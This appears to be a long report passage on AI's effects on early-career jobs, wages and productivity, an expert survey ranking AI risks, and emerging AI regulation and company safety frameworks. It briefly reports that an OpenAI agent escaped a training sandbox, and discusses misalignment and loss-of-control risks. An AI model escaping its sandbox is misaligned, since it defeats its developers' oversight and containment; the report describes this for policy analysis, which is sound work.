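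Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use hired and lost young workers at the same rates as workplaces that didn't, so the firms adopting chatbots were not driving the decline.

This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in junior jobs, but it has limitations. The records end in December 2024, when companies mostly had chatbots and few agents. The comparison is also less clear because 40% of workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots had still used one at work. And a firm can lose work to AI without adopting any. If one law office adopts AI, needs fewer juniors per case and takes clients from another, both might hire fewer juniors, and comparing them would miss AI's effect.

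The two offices would also look alike if neither had gained much from AI but both expected to need fewer junior staff in a few years.

### 1.5 million jobs below the trend

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. According to Irwin and Brown's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), the report found that the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had continued on its 2005–2019 path. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired.

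The 1.5 million figure compares white-collar employment with its own past trend, not with another group of workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the rest is growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen. The result depends heavily on that trend. If white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019 anyway, there would be no gap. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree as possible causes.

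The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell, so a general recession doesn't explain the decline. An earlier summary, the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), also notes that output in finance, information and business services kept growing while employment in those sectors shrank. Firms were producing more with fewer people, but correcting overhiring and simplifying the organisation would also have that effect.

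Job advertisements provide a better comparison. In the year to June 2026, the share of advertisements for entry-level jobs was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed across the broader economy. This agrees with the payroll study, and the effect is much smaller than the headline figure of 1.5 million suggests.

RAISE US has a reason to find that AI displaces workers, since its purpose is to help workers change careers. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, reports that it started with more than $500 million for this work and that its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. The partners' interests are less clear, since the finding makes their products look both powerful and harmful.

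Workers rarely say that AI has taken their job. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 US workers for the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while 9% reported a promotion they connected with AI. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, and it leaves out the main group in the other studies, people who were never hired. A rejected applicant can't know whether the firm would have hired more people without AI.

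### Cuts made in expectation

Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, thinks that expectation is one of the main reasons graduates can't find work. In BambooHR's *The first step in the career ladder has vanished*, Levanon explains that employers expect AI to automate many jobs soon and therefore see no reason to hire and train a new graduate today. (Levanon also blames a surplus of graduates, whose numbers are growing faster than the jobs that require a degree.)

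A hypothetical example shows why this is reasonable for an employer. Suppose a new graduate costs a firm $40,000 to recruit and train, then earns it $15,000 a year more than their salary. If the firm expects the job to last five years, it gains $35,000 by hiring. If it expects AI to do the job in two years, it would lose $10,000, so it doesn't hire. This calculation doesn't depend on how well AI does the job now, so the firm would leave the post empty even if today's system failed at half of the work.

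The firm's experienced staff are safer because it has already paid to train them. Each of them earns the firm $15,000 a year for as long as the job lasts, even if that is only two years. Expectation alone can therefore produce the pattern in the payroll data: less hiring, no more dismissals than before, and hardly any effect on older workers. It could also explain why Danish firms without chatbots cut their junior posts as much as firms with chatbots did.

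That doesn't prove expectation is the cause. Fewer people are changing jobs throughout the US economy, and a general slowdown in hiring hurts people looking for their first job. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users hand tasks to Claude, which suggests that AI's present abilities matter too, although employers may expect automation soonest where they can already see it.

A graduate can lose the chance of a job in 2026 because of an AI system that employers expect in 2028. Even if the system arrives late, the graduate has still missed two years of experience. The claim that social harms depend on AI first being reliable and safe might be true of a mass replacement of workers, which would require systems that do the work.

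Some employers misjudge what AI can do now, as well as what it will do in the future. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The staff union replied that calls were increasing. The bank reversed the decision the following month and admitted that the jobs weren't redundant. The payments company Klarna stopped hiring in 2023, and in early 2024 it announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. A year later, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, conceded that focusing too much on cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began recruiting people for that work again.

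Better reliability tests might have prevented both mistakes. They would do much less about employers who know that today's systems are unreliable and are betting on better ones. That bet isn't foolish, given how quickly models have improved.

Employers probably misjudge AI more often than reversals like these suggest. A bank that cuts 45 jobs soon notices if customers are waiting longer on the phone, and it knows whose jobs it cut. But a firm that skips a year of graduate recruitment may not notice its mistake until years later, when it has nobody to promote, and it has no record of the people it would have hired.

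Companies also sometimes blame AI for cuts that have little to do with it. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, said that technology companies are using AI as an excuse for having hired too many people. An executive at one company that had publicly blamed AI admitted to him that the cuts were really "right-sizing". Investors would rather hear that a company is becoming more efficient than that it misjudged its hiring. A count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI therefore includes jobs that AI now does, jobs that managers hope it will do, and jobs that were not needed.

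### The shrinking share of income paid to workers

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production, in the third quarter of 2026. It adds that 2026 may be the first full year below half in records going back to 1929. This appears to fit the bargaining-power argument, but the share has been falling, with interruptions, for decades.

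A rough calculation shows how much of the fall in the labour share AI could explain. The US economy produces about $34 trillion a year, so one percentage point of income is about $340 billion. If the 1.5 million missing white-collar workers had each received $100,000 in pay and benefits, and total income had stayed the same, the labour share would be a little under half a point higher, just enough to bring it back to about 50%. But this assumes that AI caused the whole shortfall in workers and that none of those people is earning anything elsewhere, so AI's actual effect is probably much smaller.

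*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, directly estimates lost wages. Edlich and Slok compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using Anthropic's data to identify those in which people use AI most. Real wage growth in those occupations fell by 6.7% after 2023, and by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter, while top earners saw no significant effect. They estimate the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each. That would matter a great deal to the workers, but it is less than 0.1% of national income.

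Edlich and Slok found lower pay and no lost jobs, while the payroll study found lost jobs and little effect on pay. One possible reason is that Edlich and Slok average over all ages, which would hide a fall in employment among young workers. Their wage result may also have a cause other than AI, since low-paid workers' wages rose unusually fast after the pandemic, when employers were short of staff, and that growth would have slowed anyway.

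The labour share is also a poor measure of AI's effects. Gross domestic income includes depreciation, the value that equipment loses each year. Data-centre computers lose their value quickly, so a boom in data centres raises depreciation and lowers the labour share, even if nobody's pay falls and no owner gets richer. But rising share prices don't count as income from production, so the 49.6% doesn't include investors' gains on AI stocks.

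### Productivity

If AI were already doing a large part of people's work well, output per hour should be rising faster. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement in recent years comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI.

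Furman is a little more optimistic. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in all. Furman guesses in 冯's article that AI may have contributed about half a percentage point of that total, roughly a thirtieth. Mihov sees no AI miracle, and calculates that firms got less output from the same equipment and workers in 2026 than before.

AI may have harmed workers even though productivity growth is low. Acemoglu's "so-so" automation displaces people while adding almost nothing to output, and a firm that stops hiring because of what it expects AI to do adds no output either. But low productivity growth means there isn't yet much extra wealth to compensate anyone with.

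### Gains from building and buying

Data centres have so far had a larger effect on the economy than the AI inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) estimates that the US now spends about $840 billion a year on data centres and their equipment, or 2.5% of its output. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending above that trend amounted to 1.3% of output but had raised output by only about 0.3%, mostly because companies imported about three quarters of the extra goods.

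The boom in share prices roughly doubles the effect, to 0.6%, because shareholders feel richer and spend more. Together, the two have lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. Demand for data centres has therefore probably created more jobs so far than the attention paid to AI layoffs suggests. These estimates come from only one model, as Furman points out, and they leave out any gain from using AI.

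Furman had earlier calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of growth (Fortune, 2025). He warned at the time against concluding that the economy would have stood still without AI, because without the boom interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown more. The 92% is this investment's share of growth and doesn't measure the effect of the spending. The later study's estimate of that effect is 0.3%.

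Other industries have shrunk. Private investment apart from data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction has fallen 22% in a year, and office construction 13%. Higher interest rates are also holding back housebuilding, and Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips and other goods enough to increase inflation. People who never use AI may therefore still be paying more for a mortgage or laptop because of it. But AI did not cause all of the fall in other construction, since offices had already lost tenants to remote work.

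The largest gains have gone to shareholders. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Those seven have more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market has risen by about half. The richest tenth of households own most US shares, so the boom has widened the wealth gap even though AI's effect on wages is uncertain.

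Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn, so this change in who holds wealth did not require reliable AI. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) reports that productivity may have to nearly triple for the investment to pay off. If it doesn't, shareholders could lose much of their gains. Furman's model suggests that the end of the boom would lower growth by about half a percentage point the following year, well short of a recession, but people who never owned the shares would bear part of that loss.

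Some workers have also gained. In Denmark, people who used chatbots were more likely to change occupation, and those who changed saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers' earnings. They may already have been more ambitious, so AI may not be the reason. In the payroll study, employment of workers over 40 grew faster in occupations where people mostly work together with Claude. Rinehart (2026) argued in testimony to the US Senate that the workers AI is most likely to replace are not the ones who benefit from it. An experienced accountant can spot a chatbot's mistakes and use the rest of its answer, but a graduate who might have learned to do this on the job now has more trouble getting hired.

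## What experts and the public rank first

Payroll records can show that employers hired fewer graduates, but people have to judge whether that matters more than a wave of cyberattacks or an AI system that escapes control. In late 2025, researchers asked 272 specialists in AI risk to make such judgments. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, reports their answers for 24 risks, with misuse, unemployment and failures of reliability and safety all on the same scale.

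### How the experts answered

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. The researchers state that the bank had no influence on the data or the analysis.

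For each risk, the experts spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments take no new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Catastrophic harm means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparably severe damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

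| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With pragmatic measures, five stayed above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). No risk fell below 5%, so the risk from unreliable systems, which the study calls "lack of capability or robustness", was between 5% and 10%.

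It would be wrong to add these chances together. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and that one kind of harm may affect another. The overlap also makes it harder to use the ranking to decide between safety and the social harms. "Dangerous capabilities", at the top, covers mass harm from criminals, misaligned systems and faulty systems alike. Unreliability appears twice, because false information that a system produces by accident has its own category. That category had a 12.8% chance of catastrophe without new measures and was among the five risks with the highest average severity. (Those five averages ran from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means very little.)

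Competition is on the list because it makes developers more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, calling it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If he is right, unreliable systems have a partly social cause, so anyone who wants reliability first also has a reason to address competition.

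### What remains after sensible measures

Misalignment starts out roughly level with power centralization, but with pragmatic measures it ends two points below both power centralization and the risk of inequality and unemployment. An opponent of sequencing could argue that the social dangers need more attention now, because they will persist while pragmatic measures nearly halve the danger from misalignment. One expert called power centralization "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

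But the same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. The chance of catastrophe falls by eight percentage points for misalignment and seven for power centralization, so if the two efforts cost the same, work on misalignment reduces risk slightly more. The remaining risk shows where harm is still likely, but not where another year of work would do the most good. The researchers didn't ask what any measure would cost or how well it would work.

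If five years of sensible effort still leave an 11% chance of catastrophe from unemployment and inequality, the remedies may be too weak or too slow. Slow remedies have to start early, regardless of progress on misalignment.

A two-point gap is also small for a survey like this, in which the 95% confidence interval for power centralization without new measures runs from 12.1% to 24.8%. The two risks fall by similar proportions, about 47% for misalignment and about 39% for power centralization.

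The wording of the second scenario may explain part of the gap. The researchers deliberately kept it short and didn't list measures, and they acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. For misalignment, an expert might think of better testing at a few laboratories. For unemployment, the same expert might think of retraining courses, and leave out wage insurance or a wide distribution of shares in AI companies as too expensive to be "pragmatic". In that case, the 11% would be the risk left after modest measures, and stronger ones might reduce it much further.

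The experts' comments on misalignment were more pessimistic than the fall from 17% to 9% suggests. Before the third round, the researchers showed the panel an AI-written summary of 12 comments. Most of the comments expressed doubt that pragmatic measures would be enough, and one expert expected them to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". The experts who commented may have been more worried than the rest of the panel.

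Neither scenario tests whether the order matters, because in the second one companies and governments work on every risk at once. A direct test would need at least two more scenarios, one in which they work only on reliability and safety and one in which they take only social measures. The experts could then say whether safe systems would reduce unemployment, or whether calmer politics would make misalignment less likely.

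Because of the five-year limit, the scores also don't test the mootness claim. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI in 2035 could give misalignment a low score for the period to 2030 and still think it matters more than everything else on the list.

### What counts as a catastrophe

The experts had to compare very different harms on one scale. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, lists ten kinds of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy. If a risk could cause several of them, the experts were to rate it by the most severe. Neither unemployment nor loss of bargaining power is on the list, so anyone rating those had to treat them as lost money or damaged rights.

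The scale describes its top level of financial loss as economic collapse, but that level starts at $100 billion, only about 0.3% of annual US output. Edlich and Slok estimate that US workers are losing $28 billion a year in wages to AI, which would add up to $140 billion over five years. An expert who expected losses of that size, and counted wages, should have put the chance of catastrophe close to 100%. The average was 11%, which suggests that most experts had in mind something closer to economic collapse. At least one expert did use the dollar threshold, and judged discrimination by AI against $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years.

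The top level has no upper limit, so a million deaths and the death of everybody get the same score, but the argument for putting safety first depends on the difference. A reader can't tell whether the 9% for misalignment consists mostly of expensive accidents or mostly of human extinction.

Another expert asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part or only the harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The study's question about harm "from" each risk could mean either. The expert gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover, some of them would miss out anyway. The same problem applies to unemployment, since some people who lose work to AI would otherwise have lost it to a recession or a foreign competitor.

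### Different judges for different risks

The experts rated the severity only of risks they said they knew about. Of these experts, 125 said they knew about misalignment, 80 about power centralization, 66 about inequality and unemployment, and 34 about environmental harm. The 9% and the 11% therefore come from partly different groups. People often choose a field because its dangers worry them, and the researchers warn that experts may be especially concerned about their own areas. If labour specialists were more worried than computer scientists, the two-point gap could appear even if the risks were equal.

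Averages can also hide deep disagreement. If three quarters of a hypothetical panel gave misalignment a 2% chance of catastrophe and the rest gave it 30%, the average would be 9%, a figure nobody on the panel believed. The researchers found that experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes, and that misalignment and power centralization were among the more disputed risks. Some experts doubted that today's kinds of AI have goals of their own.

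Specialists also tend to give extreme events much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Participants in forecasting tournaments have estimated a 0.01% to 0.35% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they used a far stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths. The researchers describe their own results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", a margin wide enough that the 17% for misalignment could be about 2%.

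One question avoids the problem of separate panels because all 272 experts chose the three risks that concerned them most from the whole list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of the experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and then dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (both 21.6%). Misalignment, unreliable systems and unemployment were outside the top five. If the experts had picked at random, 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so even the top risk got only about twice the share expected by chance.

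Some of the votes for cyberattacks may have been about fraud. One participant who chose that category described phishing and cloned voices, although fraud and scams have a separate category. The same expert's other two choices were biased decisions and misinformation, because such risks "don't depend on speculative breakthroughs" and are already happening. That expert would reject the claim that these three harms depend on AI first being reliable and safe.

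### Three groups with no order between them

Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, but don't rank them. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliability and loss of control, which Soares also put together in his minimum standard. Systemic risks cover the labour market and threats to human autonomy.

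This classification doesn't put the three groups in any order. Bengio and colleagues also distinguish risks that are already causing documented harm from risks that are more uncertain but could be severe. Both kinds can fall within the same group. Malicious use, for example, includes everyday scams and the possible use of AI to make biological weapons.

Bengio and colleagues limited the 2026 edition to risks that arise at the frontier of AI's capabilities, so they dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage but kept the labour market. This gives the dependence claim a little support, because it treats harm to workers as growing with AI's capabilities. But they selected risks by capability rather than reliability, and they grouped job losses with loss of control as emerging risks instead of treating job losses as a later one.

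Chapter length is a rough measure of how much attention each subject received. Malicious use takes up 26 pages, malfunctions 13 and systemic risks 12. Unreliability and the labour market have five pages each, and loss of control has eight. Length may only reflect how much evidence there was to describe, but the social harms were clearly not an afterthought.

### What the public worries about

Ordinary users seem to rank reliability higher than the experts do. In Anthropic's 2026 study of more than 80,000 people, participants mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern. This is the best evidence that Soares's minimum standard matches what people want from AI.

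It is weaker evidence of which problem is worst. The participants were Claude users, who see its mistakes regularly, but few are likely to have seen anyone use it to build a weapon. People who avoid AI, or who lost work to it without ever using it, could not take part. A worry can also be common without being serious. If a chatbot's errors waste ten minutes a week for each of a hundred million people, nearly everyone will complain about them, though no single error does much damage. In the Delphi panel, excessive trust in AI similarly ranked eighth when experts chose their top concerns but only twentieth for severity.

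A person can want both a more accurate chatbot and protection from being replaced by it, so complaints about errors don't show that people want governments to leave fraud or unemployment until later.

### Whether attention runs out

People on both sides of the argument often assume that attention is limited, so concern for one kind of harm takes attention away from the other. Critics of the safety-first view, for example, have argued that warnings of human extinction distract people from the damage AI is already doing.

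Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read headlines about its present harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. The participants then rated how much various risks worried them.

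Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe. The experiments had enough participants that they would probably have detected it if the headlines had greatly distracted people from present harms.

The experiments are good evidence that people can worry about extinction and bias at once, but they don't show that institutions can act on both at once. The design makes it easy to worry about everything, because participants can give extinction a higher score without taking points away from bias. A minister who spends a week on one bill can't spend that week on another. Reading a few headlines is also a weak substitute for years of news coverage, and the participants weren't the editors, officials and donors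 who decide what gets time and money.

A better test would give people a fixed budget to divide. The Delphi panel's choice of three risks was a little like this, and the experts spread their choices widely instead of concentrating on either safety or the social harms. But the researchers didn't vary what the experts read beforehand, so the answers can't show whether reading about one risk made the experts less likely to choose another.

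The 272 experts said they knew, on average, more than eight of the 24 areas (2,296 in total), so they weren't split into one camp studying control and another studying society. Even so, about 46% claimed knowledge of misalignment and 47% of unreliable systems, compared with 24% for inequality and unemployment. Specialists in AI risk may neglect work and income, or the people who study those subjects may be labour economists, who wouldn't join a panel on AI risk.

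Attention is most likely to run short where the same people have to deal with every risk. For nearly all the risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, with median ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5. They gave users and the wider public similarly high ratings for vulnerability, but at most moderate ratings for responsibility. The people most exposed to the harm therefore have little say in which risk gets priority.

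Within a company or a government, though, different people work on making AI safe and on limiting its social harms. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* suggests that problems such as market concentration and the replacement of human labour may need competition policy and labour protections as well as guardrails on models. An official who drafts rules on unemployment benefits couldn't easily switch to looking for hidden goals in a language model. The two kinds of work therefore compete much more for ministers' time and for funding than for skilled staff.

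Money is harder to divide into two categories. A grant for training a model to refuse requests for malware could count as safety research or as misuse prevention, so any comparison of research budgets depends on how it classifies such grants. Some funders would also be unlikely to pay for the alternative. For example, a donor who gives to RAISE US because they care about retraining workers might not give the same sum to alignment research. But its partners in the AI industry could spend any money they contribute on either.

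## How laws and companies set the order

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to Soares's minimum standard, but the EU addressed other harms first. It banned eight uses of AI in February 2025, almost three years before its main rules on accuracy begin to apply.

### Accuracy without a number

Article 15 of the Act covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. These systems must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The European Commission's *Article 15*, which gives the full text, sets no minimum figure. The seller has to state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions. If a seller declares that its software sorts 90% of applications correctly, a regulator will have to decide whether 90%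 is appropriate. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to myctrl.tools' *Art. 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*.

Official technical standards are meant to make the duty more precise, and the law presumes that a company that follows them complies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Partly because of these delays, lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. Article 15 now applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices.

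This delay is a warning for anyone who wants to deal with unemployment only after AI meets a minimum standard. Europe's standards bodies have worked for more than three years on a limited list of uses and still haven't finished. More time may not be enough, since *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) finds legal shortcomings in the robustness rules themselves. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only provided more time. The Commission estimates that compliance costs €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026).

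The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine bans, none of which needed a technical standard. They include bans on harmful manipulation, social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth, on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect in December 2026. A social-scoring system would be illegal even if it never made a mistake. Lawmakers can write a ban quickly because they only have to name the use, but they can't protect bookkeepers' jobs by banning bookkeeping software.

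### State laws about catastrophes

California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

| Law | In force from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
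| RAISE Act (New York) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

SB 53 requires each large developer to write its own framework but doesn't set a minimum level of reliability for models. The state can fine a developer for failing to publish its framework or for breaking it. Detailed promises therefore give a developer more ways to break its framework than vague ones do.

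In New York, the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which the law starts to apply. The EU's maximum of 3% would be $15 million for the same company. For a company with a hundred times the revenue, the EU's maximum would be $1.5 billion, while New York's would still be $1 million.

SB 53 covers both misuse and loss of control and puts neither first. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Ordinary fraud falls outside this definition. Even if the $632 million in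 AI-related investment fraud that the FBI counted had been a single incident, it would fall below the $1 billion threshold.

### Withdrawn for being too good at hacking

In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump set up a framework for the US government to examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order calls this framework "voluntary" and explicitly rules out licensing. Just Security argues that a compulsory framework would have needed a basis in an existing law or a new one from Congress.

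Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, but the controls led Anthropic to withdraw both models for all users. Both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI got approval for a wider release on about 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

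The government's stated worry was misuse. Mythos was very good at hacking, so a higher reliability score might have been a reason to hold it back. The case also shows that a government can act on misuse within days, without first deciding how reliable a general system should be.

But nobody outside the process knows what standard a model has to meet, because the administration has refused to publish the framework it finished in August. Commentators with different politics consider the process a de facto licensing system, including Lee (2026) in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* and the Foundation for American Innovation (2026) in *What Should Be Done*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the withdrawal arbitrary and suggests that the administration's feud with Anthropic may have mattered more than the model. It adds that Anthropic thinks the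 government should be able to block unsafe releases. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warns that such limits could slow US developers and help their Chinese rivals.

The Center for American Progress points out that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model and refuse it to the other. This is hypothetical, but the government knew which partners received GPT-5.6 first. A safety check can therefore affect who holds power, even if officials intend to deal with the distribution of power later.

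### Auditors before standards

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent directors. The controls cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems on their own.

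Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies agreed in December to hire auditors by 31 December and to have "minimum internal standards" by 31 January 2027. There is no date for finishing an audit. The "minimum internal standards" resemble Soares's minimum level, but each company will apparently set its own, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if they were intended to do very little.

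A company that misses the deadlines faces no legal penalty. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". The June withdrawal may give companies a stronger reason to comply than the accord.

### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

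Companies' own safety frameworks tie release to particular dangers. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance a capability that would be intolerable without enough protection, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make and use a biological weapon. It then tests each model for that capability, for example by having novices attempt a simulated task with and without the model. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer needs adequate safeguards before going further. Amazon similarly changed its model's training and filters after the model improved non-experts' radiological plans.

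Under such a framework, a model that is useless at biology needs no biological safeguards, however unreliable it is at everything else. This saves effort, but it depends on tests that can detect the danger. If a company added safeguards only after a statistically significant result, a trial as small as the 2025 laboratory trial would probably miss a real doubling of the odds of success. The company could instead add safeguards unless it can rule out a large effect, but it would then sometimes block harmless research.

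In November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that all leading developers accept shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI, *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits would loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit would be set, who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the rules.

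They want to measure capability with perplexity, as Pachocki suggested a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on its own private code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when its models began solving open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

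Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, so a limit on loss would treat them as equal, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Such a limit could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Companies' numbers also aren't comparable, because each company tests on its own code.

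Even a perfect measure of capability wouldn't show that a system is safe. Under this proposal, the safeguards would be the minimum standard, but OpenAI hasn't defined them. The definition could include measures of how consistent and predictable an agent is.

Altman and Brockman's plan comes closer to Soares's order than any other company's plan in this report, because developers would have to show they can control their AI before building anything more powerful. OpenAI says it already paused training and testing of its best models once, in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox (a closed-off computer environment), and that the pause hurt its competitive position. But the plan doesn't ask anybody to put off work on fraud or unemployment. If it delayed the most capable systems, governments would have more time to prepare for job losses.

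### Little on jobs and income

The accord, the June order and SB 53 don't cover job losses or the distribution of income. The EU's high-risk rules protect job applicants from inaccurate or unfair decisions by hiring software, but under those rules a firm that uses AI instead of hiring anybody has no duty to the people it would have hired. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to address job displacement, and argues that rules for leading models won't be enough to restore public trust. The administration's AI task force could still take up job displacement, since it has 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities (Deccan Chronicle, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*, 2026).

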